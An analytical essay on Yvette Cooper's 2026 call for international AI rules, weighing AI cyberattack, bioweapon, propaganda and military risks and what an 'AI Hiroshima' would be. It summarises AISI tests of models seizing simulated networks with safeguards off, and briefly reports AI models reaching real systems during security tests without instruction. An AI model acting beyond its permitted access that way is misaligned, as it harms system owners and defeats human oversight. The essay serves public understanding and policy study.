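# Yvette Cooper's July 2026 warning of an "AI Hiroshima" and her call for international rules

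## What Cooper said and how her argument runs

On 6 July 2026 Yvette Cooper, then Britain's Foreign Secretary, called on governments to agree international rules for artificial intelligence before a disaster forces them to. She made the argument in *Britain's place in the new world order*, an essay for *The World Today*, the magazine of the London international affairs think tank Chatham House. Governments had reached agreement on nuclear technology, she wrote, only after the world saw its power at Hiroshima. She did not want AI to follow the same course. The press soon called what she feared an "AI Hiroshima", meaning a catastrophe that shows the world what AI can do and only then prompts international agreement.

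Cooper left the Foreign Office two weeks later, but the issue remained on the department's agenda. In December, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) presented Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, as a chance to secure global limits that would prevent people from losing control of AI.

### The essay and the interview

AI is one of several subjects in the essay. Cooper opened with how world disorder affects families in Britain: a war in Europe that raises energy bills, a closed strait 3,000 miles away that raises the price of petrol, cyber-attacks that shut down British firms overnight, and smuggling gangs that make billions. She listed technological change alongside geopolitical instability, economic coercion and a damaged climate, and called the combination a "perfect storm". Her main remedy was alliances, above all closer work with Europe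 and less dependence on the United States.

PA Media, the British news agency, quoted the AI passage at greatest length. Malaysia's national news agency, Bernama, carried its report as *UK's Cooper*. Cooper saw "clear parallels" with the consensus on nuclear safety that Britain helped to build after the Second World War. In PA's summary, that consensus led to accords that let countries develop nuclear power while containing nuclear weapons. Cooper added that "global powers" had made no comparable agreements on AI. She argued that nuclear agreement came only after Hiroshima had shown the world the "terrifying power" of the bomb and people had begun to worry about who else might get it. She then said, in the sentence that made the news, "We cannot afford to wait for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima before we act."

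According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK Foreign Secretary Warns World Cannot Wait for 'AI Hiroshima'*, Cooper also wrote in the essay that she wanted Britain to use its "convening power" to address the risks of AI, and that she thought people could enjoy the benefits of new technology only "if there is sufficient international consensus on how to approach safety and guardrails". The phrase "greatest security challenge of the next decade" also comes from the essay. Bloomberg took it from an advance statement, in a story that the Malaysian newspaper The Star ran as *AI poses biggest security challenge of decade, UK's Cooper warns* (2026).

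The Guardian had published an interview with her the day before, on 5 July, which the Ukrainian site InternetUA summarised in *Загроза десятиліття* (2026) ("Threat of the decade"). In the interview she said more about who would do the harm. She spoke of "malign actors who will use technology against us", and gave as examples hybrid threats (hostile acts by states short of open war, such as sabotage, cyberattacks and disinformation), state-backed criminal groups, extremists and terrorists. These are all examples of misuse, in which people deliberately use AI for attack, crime or deception. Her quoted remarks from the essay and the interview do not mention loss of control, a different danger in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

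Her best-known forecast also comes from the interview, not the essay. "I think AI is going to end up being the dominant foreign policy issue," she told the Guardian, predicting that this would happen within two years. This is separate from her claim about security, because AI could fill diplomats' time through trade disputes or competition over computer chips even if no disaster were likely.

Cooper seems to have named the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, in the interview too. In their accounts of it, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East and InternetUA report that she asked both countries, along with other leading AI nations, to agree. The sentences on AI that reporters quoted from the essay mention only "global powers".

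### How the reports changed her words

Much of the first coverage was published before the essay, which may be why the wording varies. Bloomberg reported that AI "may become" the greatest security challenge of the next decade, while The Next Web's *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' and calls for global rules* has "could become". Both verbs are the reporters' own, outside the quotation marks around Cooper's phrase, but both indicate that she hedged. The headlines dropped the hedge and turned her forecast of what might happen by 2036 into a claim about 2026. The Star's headline on Bloomberg's story said that AI "poses" the biggest challenge, and the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National used the same verb in *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK's Cooper warns* (2026).

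News reports changed the comparison with Hiroshima more. Cooper's point was that agreement on nuclear weapons came only after a disaster, and she wanted governments to reach agreement on AI before one. She did imply that AI could cause a comparable shock, since otherwise there would be no disaster to act ahead of. GMX's *Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper warns AI poses 'Hiroshima' threat without global rules* goes further and describes AI as a "Hiroshima"-style threat to humanity. The phrase probably started at the Guardian, because the web address of its article, which InternetUA linked to, contains nearly the same words. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East changed it to "Hiroshima-level". Even as a measure of scale, the comparison doesn't imply a threat to humanity, because the bomb at Hiroshima destroyed a single city.

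Chinese coverage moved even further from what Cooper had said. The headline of TechWeb's *英外交大臣发严厉警告：AI失控危害堪比广岛核爆，呼吁中美牵头监管* (2026) put the harm from out-of-control AI on a par with the Hiroshima bombing and reported that she had called on China and the United States to lead its regulation. Cooper had talked about people misusing AI, and she wanted Britain to be the convener. OECD's *UK Foreign Secretary Warns of Catastrophic AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation*, a machine-written summary in an international database of AI incidents, added "existential threats", a term she did not use in any remarks that reporters quoted.

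Some outlets also attributed a firmer policy to Cooper than she had proposed. Statement's *British Foreign Secretary Warns of Hiroshima Moment for AI* placed her among those "calling for an AI moratorium or tighter rules", though she had not asked anyone to stop building AI. In *UK Gov Steps Up Action on AI Security Risks*, Turner of the technology news site Digit expected her to say that voluntary commitments by companies were no longer enough and that the world needed binding guardrails. Turner quoted a line from "the draft of her speech". But Cooper published an essay, and neither Bloomberg nor PA Media reports that line or a demand for binding rules, so it is safer not to credit her with either.

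### Cooper and the change of government

Cooper had been in Parliament since 1997. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Yvette Cooper named health secretary* (2026) lists her earlier posts, including junior health minister under Tony Blair, chief secretary to the Treasury and home secretary. Prime Minister Keir Starmer moved her from the Home Office to the Foreign Office in a reshuffle on 5 September 2025. Harding's *Yvette Cooper replaces David Lammy as UK Foreign Secretary in major reshuffle* (2025) attributes the reshuffle to Angela Rayner's resignation as deputy prime minister. The dangers Cooper listed in the Guardian interview include gangs and terrorists, much as one would expect from a former home secretary.

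A British Foreign Secretary runs the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and represents the country to other governments. Chatham House calls the post nominally one of the top three in the cabinet, but cut off from the bargaining in the rest of Westminster. Much of the work is travel. David Cameron said in *Out-compete, out-cooperate, out-innovate* that he had visited 33 countries in almost six months in the job. Cooper did not run AI policy at home, where Britain had a separate minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan. She could propose that states negotiate and open the talks herself, but her colleagues were responsible for the rules for companies in Britain.

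When the essay appeared, Cooper was also serving in a government that was about to end. Starmer had resigned on 22 June, and Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) expected Andy Burnham, the former mayor of Greater Manchester, to become prime minister within weeks. Journalists were already speculating about Burnham's cabinet. The National's *Will Burnham appoint 10th foreign secretary since Brexit* (2026) raised the possibility that Cooper would become chancellor, the minister in charge of public finances. The Next Web cited reports tipping David Miliband, Foreign Secretary from 2007 to 2010, to replace her, and described the essay as partly "a marker of ambition". That may be right. It doesn't affect whether her argument is good, but it helps explain why a minister with so little time left wrote about Britain's whole place in the world.

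The reports had named the wrong Miliband brother. Burnham became prime minister on 20 July and moved Ed Miliband from energy secretary to Foreign Secretary, according to the government's list of *Ministerial Appointments* (2026). Cooper became health secretary the same day. Her official biography, *The Rt Hon Yvette Cooper MP*, dates her departure from the Foreign Office to fourteen days after the essay. She had no chance to turn her proposal into negotiations, and Britain's next steps on AI with other countries fell to people who had not written the proposal. Burnham kept Narayan as AI minister and gave him the right to attend cabinet.

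### Frontier AI, the AI Security Institute and guardrails

Most of the British debate is about frontier AI. The government defined the term for the AI Safety Summit it held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. BFPG's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) quotes the definition, which covers highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed" the most advanced models of the day. So a model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 does not count now, and a rule for frontier models would apply to different systems every year. Cooper wrote more loosely of "frontier technologies".

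The AI Security Institute (AISI), which Britain founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is the government body that tests these models for serious risks. It examines the most powerful models before their developers release them, work that the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, likens to crash-testing a car. Earlier in 2026, AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to the Mythos models of Anthropic, an American AI company. Anthropic had at first limited their release because it feared people would use them to find weaknesses in software. Few governments have anyone who can do this kind of testing, and AISI is a large part of why British ministers think other countries will listen to them on AI.

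Guardrails are limits and safeguards on how people build or use AI. The word covers both a treaty with inspectors and a promise on a company's website. British officials used it before Cooper did. In *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, a statement to the United Nations Security Council in September 2025, Britain welcomed a report on military AI as an opening for "new safeguards and guardrails". In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments resolved to "intensify and sustain our cooperation" on the risks of frontier AI, and noted that common principles and codes of conduct might be relevant, but the summit did not bind them to particular limits. This is presumably how Cooper could cite Bletchley as proof of British leadership and still write that there were no AI agreements comparable to the nuclear ones.

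### The argument in six premises

Cooper wrote her essay for general readers and did not number her reasons. They can be arranged as six premises, with details from the interview where the essay is general.

1. AI may become the greatest security challenge of the next decade. The claim is about what is possible, and it compares AI with every other threat that Britain faces, including the wars and economic coercion that take up much of the same essay.

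2. AI resembles nuclear technology in the way that matters. Cooper had the whole of nuclear technology in mind, power stations included. The same knowledge brings large benefits and large dangers, it can fall into the wrong hands, and agreement between states can let countries have the benefits while they contain the dangers.

3. Nuclear agreement came only after Hiroshima. This is a claim about history. "Only after" can mean simply that the bomb came first, or it can mean that governments would not have agreed without it. Cooper needs the stronger meaning, because otherwise the case tells us nothing about what governments will do when no disaster has happened.

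4. The world cannot afford to wait for an AI equivalent. Two thoughts are packed together here. One is that AI could cause a disaster of that order. The other is that the disaster would cost more than governments gain by waiting, for instance by learning which rules they really need.

5. The United States, China and other leading AI nations can agree on safety principles and standards. Principles state shared aims, while standards state what developers or governments must do or measure to meet them. Cooper said outright that such agreement was necessary. That it is possible she took for granted in asking for it.

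6. Britain can bring them together. This is what she meant by convening power: a country's ability to bring others to a negotiation that it cannot force them to join. Her evidence was Britain's part in the nuclear consensus after 1945 and the summit at Bletchley.

The conclusion is that Britain should start now to bring these countries to agreement, before anything terrible has happened.

The six are not equally important to the argument. Someone who already thinks that AI is dangerous and that delay is harmful has reason to want early rules without any mention of Hiroshima. Cooper used the history to show that governments tend to wait when left to themselves. It supports that point about AI only if AI and nuclear technology are alike in the relevant way. If they are not, the history of the 1940s is not good evidence about AI, but that would not make AI any safer.

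The proposal's practicality depends on whether the great powers can agree and whether Britain can bring them together. Someone could accept the whole warning and still expect the United States and China to refuse, or to reach a deal without Britain's help.

Cooper also argued for agreement on the grounds that people can take advantage of new technology only if there is enough international consensus on safety. If she was right, countries that failed to agree would miss out on those benefits even if an AI Hiroshima was never going to happen.

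## The threats she named: hostile states, criminals and extremists

Cooper's first premise is that AI may become the greatest security challenge of the next decade. She had in mind attacks by hostile states, state-backed criminal groups, extremists and terrorists. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, she also thought AI was changing warfare, crime and social cohesion, even as it did remarkable things in life-saving healthcare.

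Hostile states, criminals and extremists would gain different things from AI. A state's intelligence service already employs skilled hackers, so AI mainly lets it attack more targets at once. A criminal gang gets cheaper labour. Extremists may gain the most, because they seldom have the expertise for the worst attacks, and a good enough model could supply it. For all three, it matters both whether AI makes an attack easier and whether anybody is using it that way, and the evidence on those two points often differs.

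### Cyberattacks in AISI's tests

The best evidence is on cyberattacks, because researchers can test them without hurting anyone. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that an AI model has to break into and take over. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from a first look around the network to complete control. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it.

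Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the whole simulation. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI also tested it on shorter puzzles, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

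OpenAI caught up within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs in AISI's first results for the model. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, GPT-5.5 had risen to 3 in 10, and a newer version of Mythos Preview had reached 6 in 10. The newer Mythos also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before.

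The same work includes an estimate of how fast models are improving. AISI takes a set of hacking tasks, works out how long each would take a human expert, and finds the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that it was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 AISI had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then also beat that trend. The estimate is least reliable at the top end, because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of them.

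All of this was public when Cooper wrote in July. But the spring tests made attacks easier. AISI gave the models access to the network at the start, nobody was defending it, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Five months after the essay, AISI had a partial answer. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to build and models the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that the two OpenAI models solved the range the first time it was used, succeeding in every run they completed, while the slightly older GPT-5.6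 Sol never did. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished.

The low cost of the attacks may be the most important finding. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks cost a median of $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A human team with the same skills would charge far more, so if real networks turned out to be similar, cost would no longer stop many attackers.

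Real networks may differ from Zero Energy, which still has no security team to detect and respond to intruders and is smaller than most company networks. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its basic standards.

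AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which are meant to make them refuse such work. A criminal using the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra would have to get past those first. But the safeguards offer less protection if criminals can turn to equally capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, safeguards included. In the summer, AISI found that the best open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Based on similar figures, the NCSC expects open-weight models to match the December results at some point in 2027. This evidence suggests that companies can delay criminals' access to a dangerous ability by controlling who uses a model, but only by well under a year.

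### Cyberattacks in practice

For much of 2026, AI models were getting much better at hacking, but attacks did not seem to increase. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence within months. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers had since issued fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Experts had still not seen such a rise at the start of November, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

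Clubic (2026), in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, reported more than 100,000 known software flaws by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and says that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. If the total has doubled and that share has not changed, the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400. However, defenders found and fixed many of the new flaws first, and a count of flaws doesn't measure how many victims each one produced.

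On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors were reporting intruders who used software agents built to test a company's own defences. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency thinks these agents outperform human attackers because they work faster, search exhaustively, learn at once from their failures and cost little to run. The FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of these agents, which was also reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October.

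The NCSC said that the agents exploited no new weaknesses, that they were noisy and so fairly easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. But AI has made negligence more dangerous, because a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

Six days later Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the panel of MPs that questions the prime minister, that more AI-assisted attacks had been reported to the NCSC in November alone than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He did not give the numbers, so the rise could have been from a handful to a few dozen, or much larger. The comparison also counts reports, and organisations that had just read about AI-assisted attacks in the news may have been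 quicker to recognise and report one. But a jump that large in one month, after the NCSC had already noticed a rise over the autumn, is hard to attribute to better reporting alone.

#### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

Burnham had in mind a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits. The department took its online services down on 26 November after the attack, but payments continued, and job centres and phone lines stayed open. The online platform for universal credit, a benefit that millions of people claim, came back after six days. AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026) reported that online services for pensions and for personal independence payments, a disability benefit, were still down on 2 December. The department said it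 had found no evidence that anyone had taken customers' data, though some of the affected systems held such data.

Ministers and officials described AI's part in the attack inconsistently. Burnham first told MPs that the speed and nature of the activity "does indicate" that the attackers used AI tools, then confirmed in the same answer that AI had played a part. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published the same day, was more cautious, saying that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" it. Martin (2026) pointed out in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that the government has not said which agency reached this judgement, whom it suspects, or whether AI carried out the attack or only helped human hackers.

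Speed is reasonable evidence of automation, but hackers automated their work long before language models existed, so AI involvement remains only suspected until the investigation reports. Even if AI was involved, nobody outside government can say whether the attack would have failed without it. Nobody can say which of Cooper's categories the attackers belong to, either. This matters for her argument because an agreement between governments would restrain a state more than an independent gang.

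Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in a lecture that three-quarters of the past year's cyberattacks on critical national infrastructure, such as hospitals, power, water and finance, traced back to hostile states. Computer Weekly reported that he named Russia, China and Iran, and that the NCSC had handled 200 incidents affecting this infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026. These figures cover all cyberattacks, most of which may not have involved AI. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, published by RUSI, the think tank that hosted the lecture, reports that Horne also gave the NCSC's view that by 2028 attackers will probably be using AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology on a large scale.

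Defenders also use AI. Software companies use it to find flaws in their own products before anyone else does, and Horne credits it with getting weaknesses fixed faster than ever. But Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argued in September that attackers would benefit more for the time being, because they can use AI more freely and automatic defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. A hospital that lets an unreliable agent reconfigure its network might bring the network down, while an attacker whose agent fails loses only a few dollars.

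### Extremists and biological weapons

The main fear about extremists is that AI could help a small group make a biological weapon and kill many people, a far greater harm than stolen data or stopped benefit payments. Few such groups have trained scientists, and this lack of skill has probably protected the public more than any law.

Since 2024, AISI has tested AI models on private sets of questions about general biology, experimental design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates in biology get fewer than half of these right, and by December 2025 the best models scored far higher. But someone who can answer a question about a laboratory procedure may still be unable to carry it out, because much of the skill is manual or comes from noticing what has gone wrong when an experiment fails.

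*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether help from AI models made 153 novices more likely to complete a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. The help made no significant difference. This is much better evidence than a quiz because it measures what people managed to do, and it counts against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn a beginner into a competent biologist.

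The trial doesn't settle the matter for 2026, let alone for the decade Cooper was talking about. With 153 participants, it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The participants were novices, and someone with a little training might get more out of a model. The models tested are also now more than a year old. Within a year, AISI's cyber tests went from puzzles that no model could solve to whole networks that models take over unaided. Progress in biology may be slower because the physical work remains, but nobody has published a similar trial with the models of late 2026.

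Later evidence comes mostly from the companies' own risk assessments. Anthropic uses one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new kinds. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November the company judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. A company may treat a model as dangerous only because it cannot rule the danger out, so these assessments are weaker evidence of harm than a trial would be. They do show that a leading developer no longer relies on its models lacking the knowledge to help, and now depends on safeguards.

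Once a model is open, its safeguards on biology have the same weakness as those on hacking. In October 2026, AISI studied a method that removes dangerous material from the training data of open protein models. It found that the method works but may not survive further training by someone trying to restore the ability.

### Influence, fraud and images of child abuse

Cooper's worry about social cohesion predated July. In December 2025, as Foreign Secretary, she had warned of AI-made videos that aimed to weaken support for Ukraine. This is a typical hybrid threat, cheap to carry out and easy to deny. AI has cut the cost because one person can now produce convincing footage, in many versions, without actors, a studio or fluent speakers of the target language.

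It is much harder to show that such videos change minds. The strongest research is on chatbots. In large-scale experiments published in *Science* in December 2025, AISI found that chatbots shifted people's political opinions, and that the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. That is worrying because propagandists don't mind inaccuracy. But the participants had agreed to hold a conversation about politics, whereas someone who scrolls past a fake video of a Ukrainian soldier may not finish watching it, and may already hold the opinion it was made to encourage.

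There is good evidence that hostile states use AI for propaganda, but nobody has yet produced evidence that this has measurably weakened British support for Ukraine. Persuasion may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a hostile state can benefit even if nobody believes its own videos. If people assume that any video could be fake, they have a reason to dismiss real footage of atrocities.

A fraudster using an AI model can keep up thousands of conversations, where one without it could manage only a limited number, usually in one language. Other software can imitate the voice of a relative or a boss. AISI has developed a way to measure how much text-based models help with three complicated kinds of fraud and cybercrime. The harm to the public is harder to measure, because victims often don't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so crime figures can't separate AI fraud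 from other fraud.

Child abuse images are the clearest case of AI changing the nature of a crime. An offender no longer needs access to a child, because software can turn an ordinary photograph into an abusive image. Cooper was home secretary for most of 2025, the year Britain became the first country to introduce laws against AI tools used to make such images. Britain's approach is unusual because it makes the tools illegal as well as the images. That is possible because a tool built for this purpose has no legitimate use, but it would not work for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which finds software flaws for people who want to fix them as well as people who want to exploit them.

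This grave crime is a good reason for international police work. It less obviously belongs in an argument about the greatest security challenge of the decade, if that phrase means a threat to a whole country. Cooper used "security" to include the safety of families as well as the defence of the state, and much of her case about crime depends on that broader meaning.

### AI in war

Armies use AI in two main ways that bear on Cooper's claim, to choose targets and to guide drones. Targeting software sorts through more surveillance pictures and intercepted messages than human analysts could read, and suggests what to strike. Israel's military has used such systems in Gaza. Officers may approve suggestions faster than they can check them, so an error in the software could lead to a strike on the wrong building. In drone warfare, jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so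 both Russia and Ukraine have used software that lets a drone keep following its target after the link fails.

It is hard to tell how much of the killing in these wars is due to AI. Cheap drones had already transformed the front in Ukraine when most still had human pilots, and an army without AI can also hit the wrong building if its intelligence is bad. The effect on outsiders may matter more, because once software can do the flying, a group with little training could use weapons that now need practised pilots.

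Cooper's phrase "malign actors" also fits warfare badly. Britain's allies use AI in targeting, and Ukraine's drones, which Britain has helped to pay for, are part of the defence of Europe that takes up much of her essay. She could ask other governments to help stop cybercriminals and terrorists, but to limit AI in warfare, those governments would have to negotiate restrictions on their own forces. Britain's 2025 statement to the UN Security Council treated military AI as a separate subject.

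### Whether AI is the "greatest" challenge

To call AI the greatest security challenge is to compare it with other dangers, and the answer depends on what one compares.

AI has so far done much less harm than the most serious threats. Russia's war in Ukraine has killed hundreds of thousands of people, while the worst AI-assisted attack that Britain suspects it has suffered took benefit websites offline for days. This comparison can't refute Cooper, because she was making a forecast, but the harm from AI would have to grow enormously for her to be right.

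Another measure is the worst plausible outcome. The United States and Russia still have thousands of nuclear warheads, and a war between them could kill millions of people in a day. No cyberattack on record has come close to that. Of the dangers on Cooper's list, only a biological weapon could kill on anything like that scale, and the direct evidence that AI helps is weakest for biological weapons. A long attack on power and water supplies could also kill many people, though probably through slow failures that engineers could repair.

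Climate change will do damage for much longer than ten years, and much of that damage is already unavoidable. Cooper's choice of a decade therefore gives more weight to AI, which moves faster. Her case is strong on speed. None of the other dangers in her essay has changed as quickly as the ability of AI models to break into networks. Between early 2026 and December, they went from failing AISI's easier range to reliably beating its hardest one. Governments find it harder to plan for a threat that changes this fast. The NCSC now thinks that an organisation's analysis of its cyber risks is probably out of date if it was done in 2025.

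A more basic objection to ranking AI at all is that it may not be a separate threat but a multiplier of existing ones. The NCSC comes close to saying so in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), where it judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Horne said in November that the risk was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because old weaknesses were now so easy to find. If Russian hackers use AI to shut down a British hospital, that is an attack by Russia, and anyone who ranks "AI" above "Russia" has counted the same attack under two headings.

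This objection seems right about most of the evidence from 2026, but it weakens Cooper's superlative more than her case for rules. A threat multiplier can be worth governing if it strengthens many attackers at once, because a single safeguard in a widely used model hinders Russian intelligence, ransomware gangs and lone extremists alike. A large enough increase in scale also creates a new kind of threat. If a complex network attack costs $168, people who could never have attempted one will do so, including people no intelligence agency has heard of. The novices in the biology trial did not reach that point with 2025 models. In hacking, the December tests suggest that it is close for anyone who can get an equally capable model without its safeguards.

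The multiplier view also assumes that there is always a human attacker. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords, though nobody had told them to attack those systems. These are cases of loss of control, which Cooper does not mention in her reported quotations and which the British government took up in November. They are the best reason to treat AI as a danger in its own right, and someone who thinks they are likely to get much worse has a stronger argument for the word "greatest" than Cooper gave.

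Considering misuse alone, her cautious claim that AI "may become" the greatest security challenge holds up. It could do so if open models soon hack as well as the best closed ones do now, or if a future model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Open models look likely to reach that level of hacking within about a year, which would cause a great deal of disruption and crime. But AI would rival nuclear war as a threat only if something like the biological weapon scenario happened.

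## What would count as an AI Hiroshima

An event would count as an AI Hiroshima only if it seriously harmed people, showed the public what AI can do, and led governments to reach agreement. Nobody could be sure on the day that an event qualified, because the agreement would come later. A catastrophe that governments failed to respond to would not qualify, though it would be worse than the one Cooper described.

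Cooper didn't define "AI Hiroshima". The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 was a mass killing, a public demonstration of a new power and, on her account, a spur to negotiation. An event involving AI could resemble it in only one of these ways.

### Killing, demonstration and negotiation

Estimates of the deaths at Hiroshima usually range from about 70,000 to about 140,000. American investigators reached the lower figure in the 1940s. Xinhua's *Japan's Hiroshima marks 81st anniversary of atomic bombing* (2026) gives the higher one, which counts deaths by the end of 1945. Gulf Today's *Japan's aging atomic bomb survivors speak out against nuclear weapons* (2025) gives more than 200,000 deaths for Hiroshima and Nagasaki together by the end of 1945. UN News (2026) puts the deaths from the two blasts at around 120,000, with a similar number dying later of burns and radiation injuries.

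If an AI Hiroshima is defined by its death toll, AI would have to play a decisive part in the deaths of tens of thousands of people within a short time, whether or not anyone found out about its role. No known AI incident has come close to this.

If the demonstration is what matters, the event has to be public and recognizably caused by AI, and it has to reveal an ability that most governments had doubted or ignored. Deaths make a demonstration harder to dismiss, but they are not necessary. In June 1945 James Franck and other scientists on the American bomb project proposed showing the weapon to other countries in a desert or on a barren island. The Trinity test in New Mexico the next month released more energy than the Hiroshima bomb, but it was secret, so only insiders learned from it.

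If negotiation is the test, an event counts as an AI Hiroshima only if it causes governments that had refused to agree on limits to start agreeing to them. Whether Hiroshima itself had that effect is a separate historical dispute.

Cooper's sentence mainly describes people learning what a technology can do, fearing who will use it next, and then agreeing on rules. In the full version, which GMX quotes, she says agreement came only after the world saw the bomb's power "and asked what would happen if it fell into the wrong hands". She does not mention the number of dead. The Next Web left out the "wrong hands" clause, which makes her seem to say that the destruction alone produced the agreement.

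The killing still matters to her argument because it is the reason not to wait for such an event. If a harmless demonstration could get governments to negotiate, Britain would have nothing to fear from it and might even want to arrange one.

### Other kinds of disaster

A warning shot is a smaller event that reveals a danger before the worst harm occurs. One happened in the summer of 2026, when AI models reached real computer systems during security tests. Governments can learn from a warning shot while little harm has been done, but they can also ignore it.

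The Chernobyl reactor explosion of 1986 was an accident with a technology that people had used for decades. It showed how badly a reactor's designers, its operators and a government could fail, but it did not reveal a new capability. Accidents like this can also move governments to act. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a Chatham House paper published four months before Cooper's essay, credits Chernobyl with bringing about binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. If an AI system that ran part of the banking network failed and froze payments across several countries, Chernobyl would be a better comparison than Hiroshima.

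Slow cumulative harm would not count as an AI Hiroshima, because there is no single moment when the world sees it. Human extinction would not count either, because nobody would be left to negotiate. Cooper's comparison assumes that most of the world survives and learns from the event. People who fear extinction are therefore worried about something else, and they might consider even a terrible AI Hiroshima better than the outcome they fear.

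AI could also help to cause a nuclear war. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) describes several ways this could happen. Commanders under stress might trust a computer's advice over their own judgement. An enemy might feed the software false data, or appear to attack the nuclear arsenal by attacking a network that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. Such a war could kill far more people than died at Hiroshima, but it would mainly show the power of nuclear weapons, which the world already knows about. The remedies also differ. Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association in Washington, wants nuclear-armed states to keep early-warning software physically disconnected from the authority to launch, which a general agreement on frontier AI might not cover.

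### Four test cases

Suppose attackers used AI to shut down a national power grid for weeks. When much of Texas lost power for several days in February 2021, the state counted 246 deaths from the winter storm. A national blackout lasting weeks would probably kill many more, through cold, failed medical equipment and unsafe water, but perhaps not tens of thousands. Everyone would notice the blackout, but it might not teach them much about AI, because human hackers had already cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine for a few hours in 2015. Investigators would have to show that AI had done something a human team could not, such as breaking into every control centre at once. If the attackers worked for a hostile state, the victims would also be more likely to want retaliation than talks about AI. The attack could be an AI Hiroshima, but only if the evidence of AI's part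 were public and convincing.

An AI-assisted epidemic could kill many times more people than the bomb did, and by death toll it would plainly count. But if its origin were disputed, it could fail completely as a demonstration of AI's danger. Scientists and governments still disagree about how COVID-19 began, and proving that a chatbot had helped someone make a virus would be harder than proving that the virus came from a laboratory. If the culprit had used an open-weight model on a private computer, no company would have a record of the conversation. Governments might then agree on tighter rules for laboratories and do nothing about AI. This case supports Cooper's conclusion better than her comparison does, because it suggests that governments waiting for a disaster to settle the argument about AI could suffer one and still disagree.

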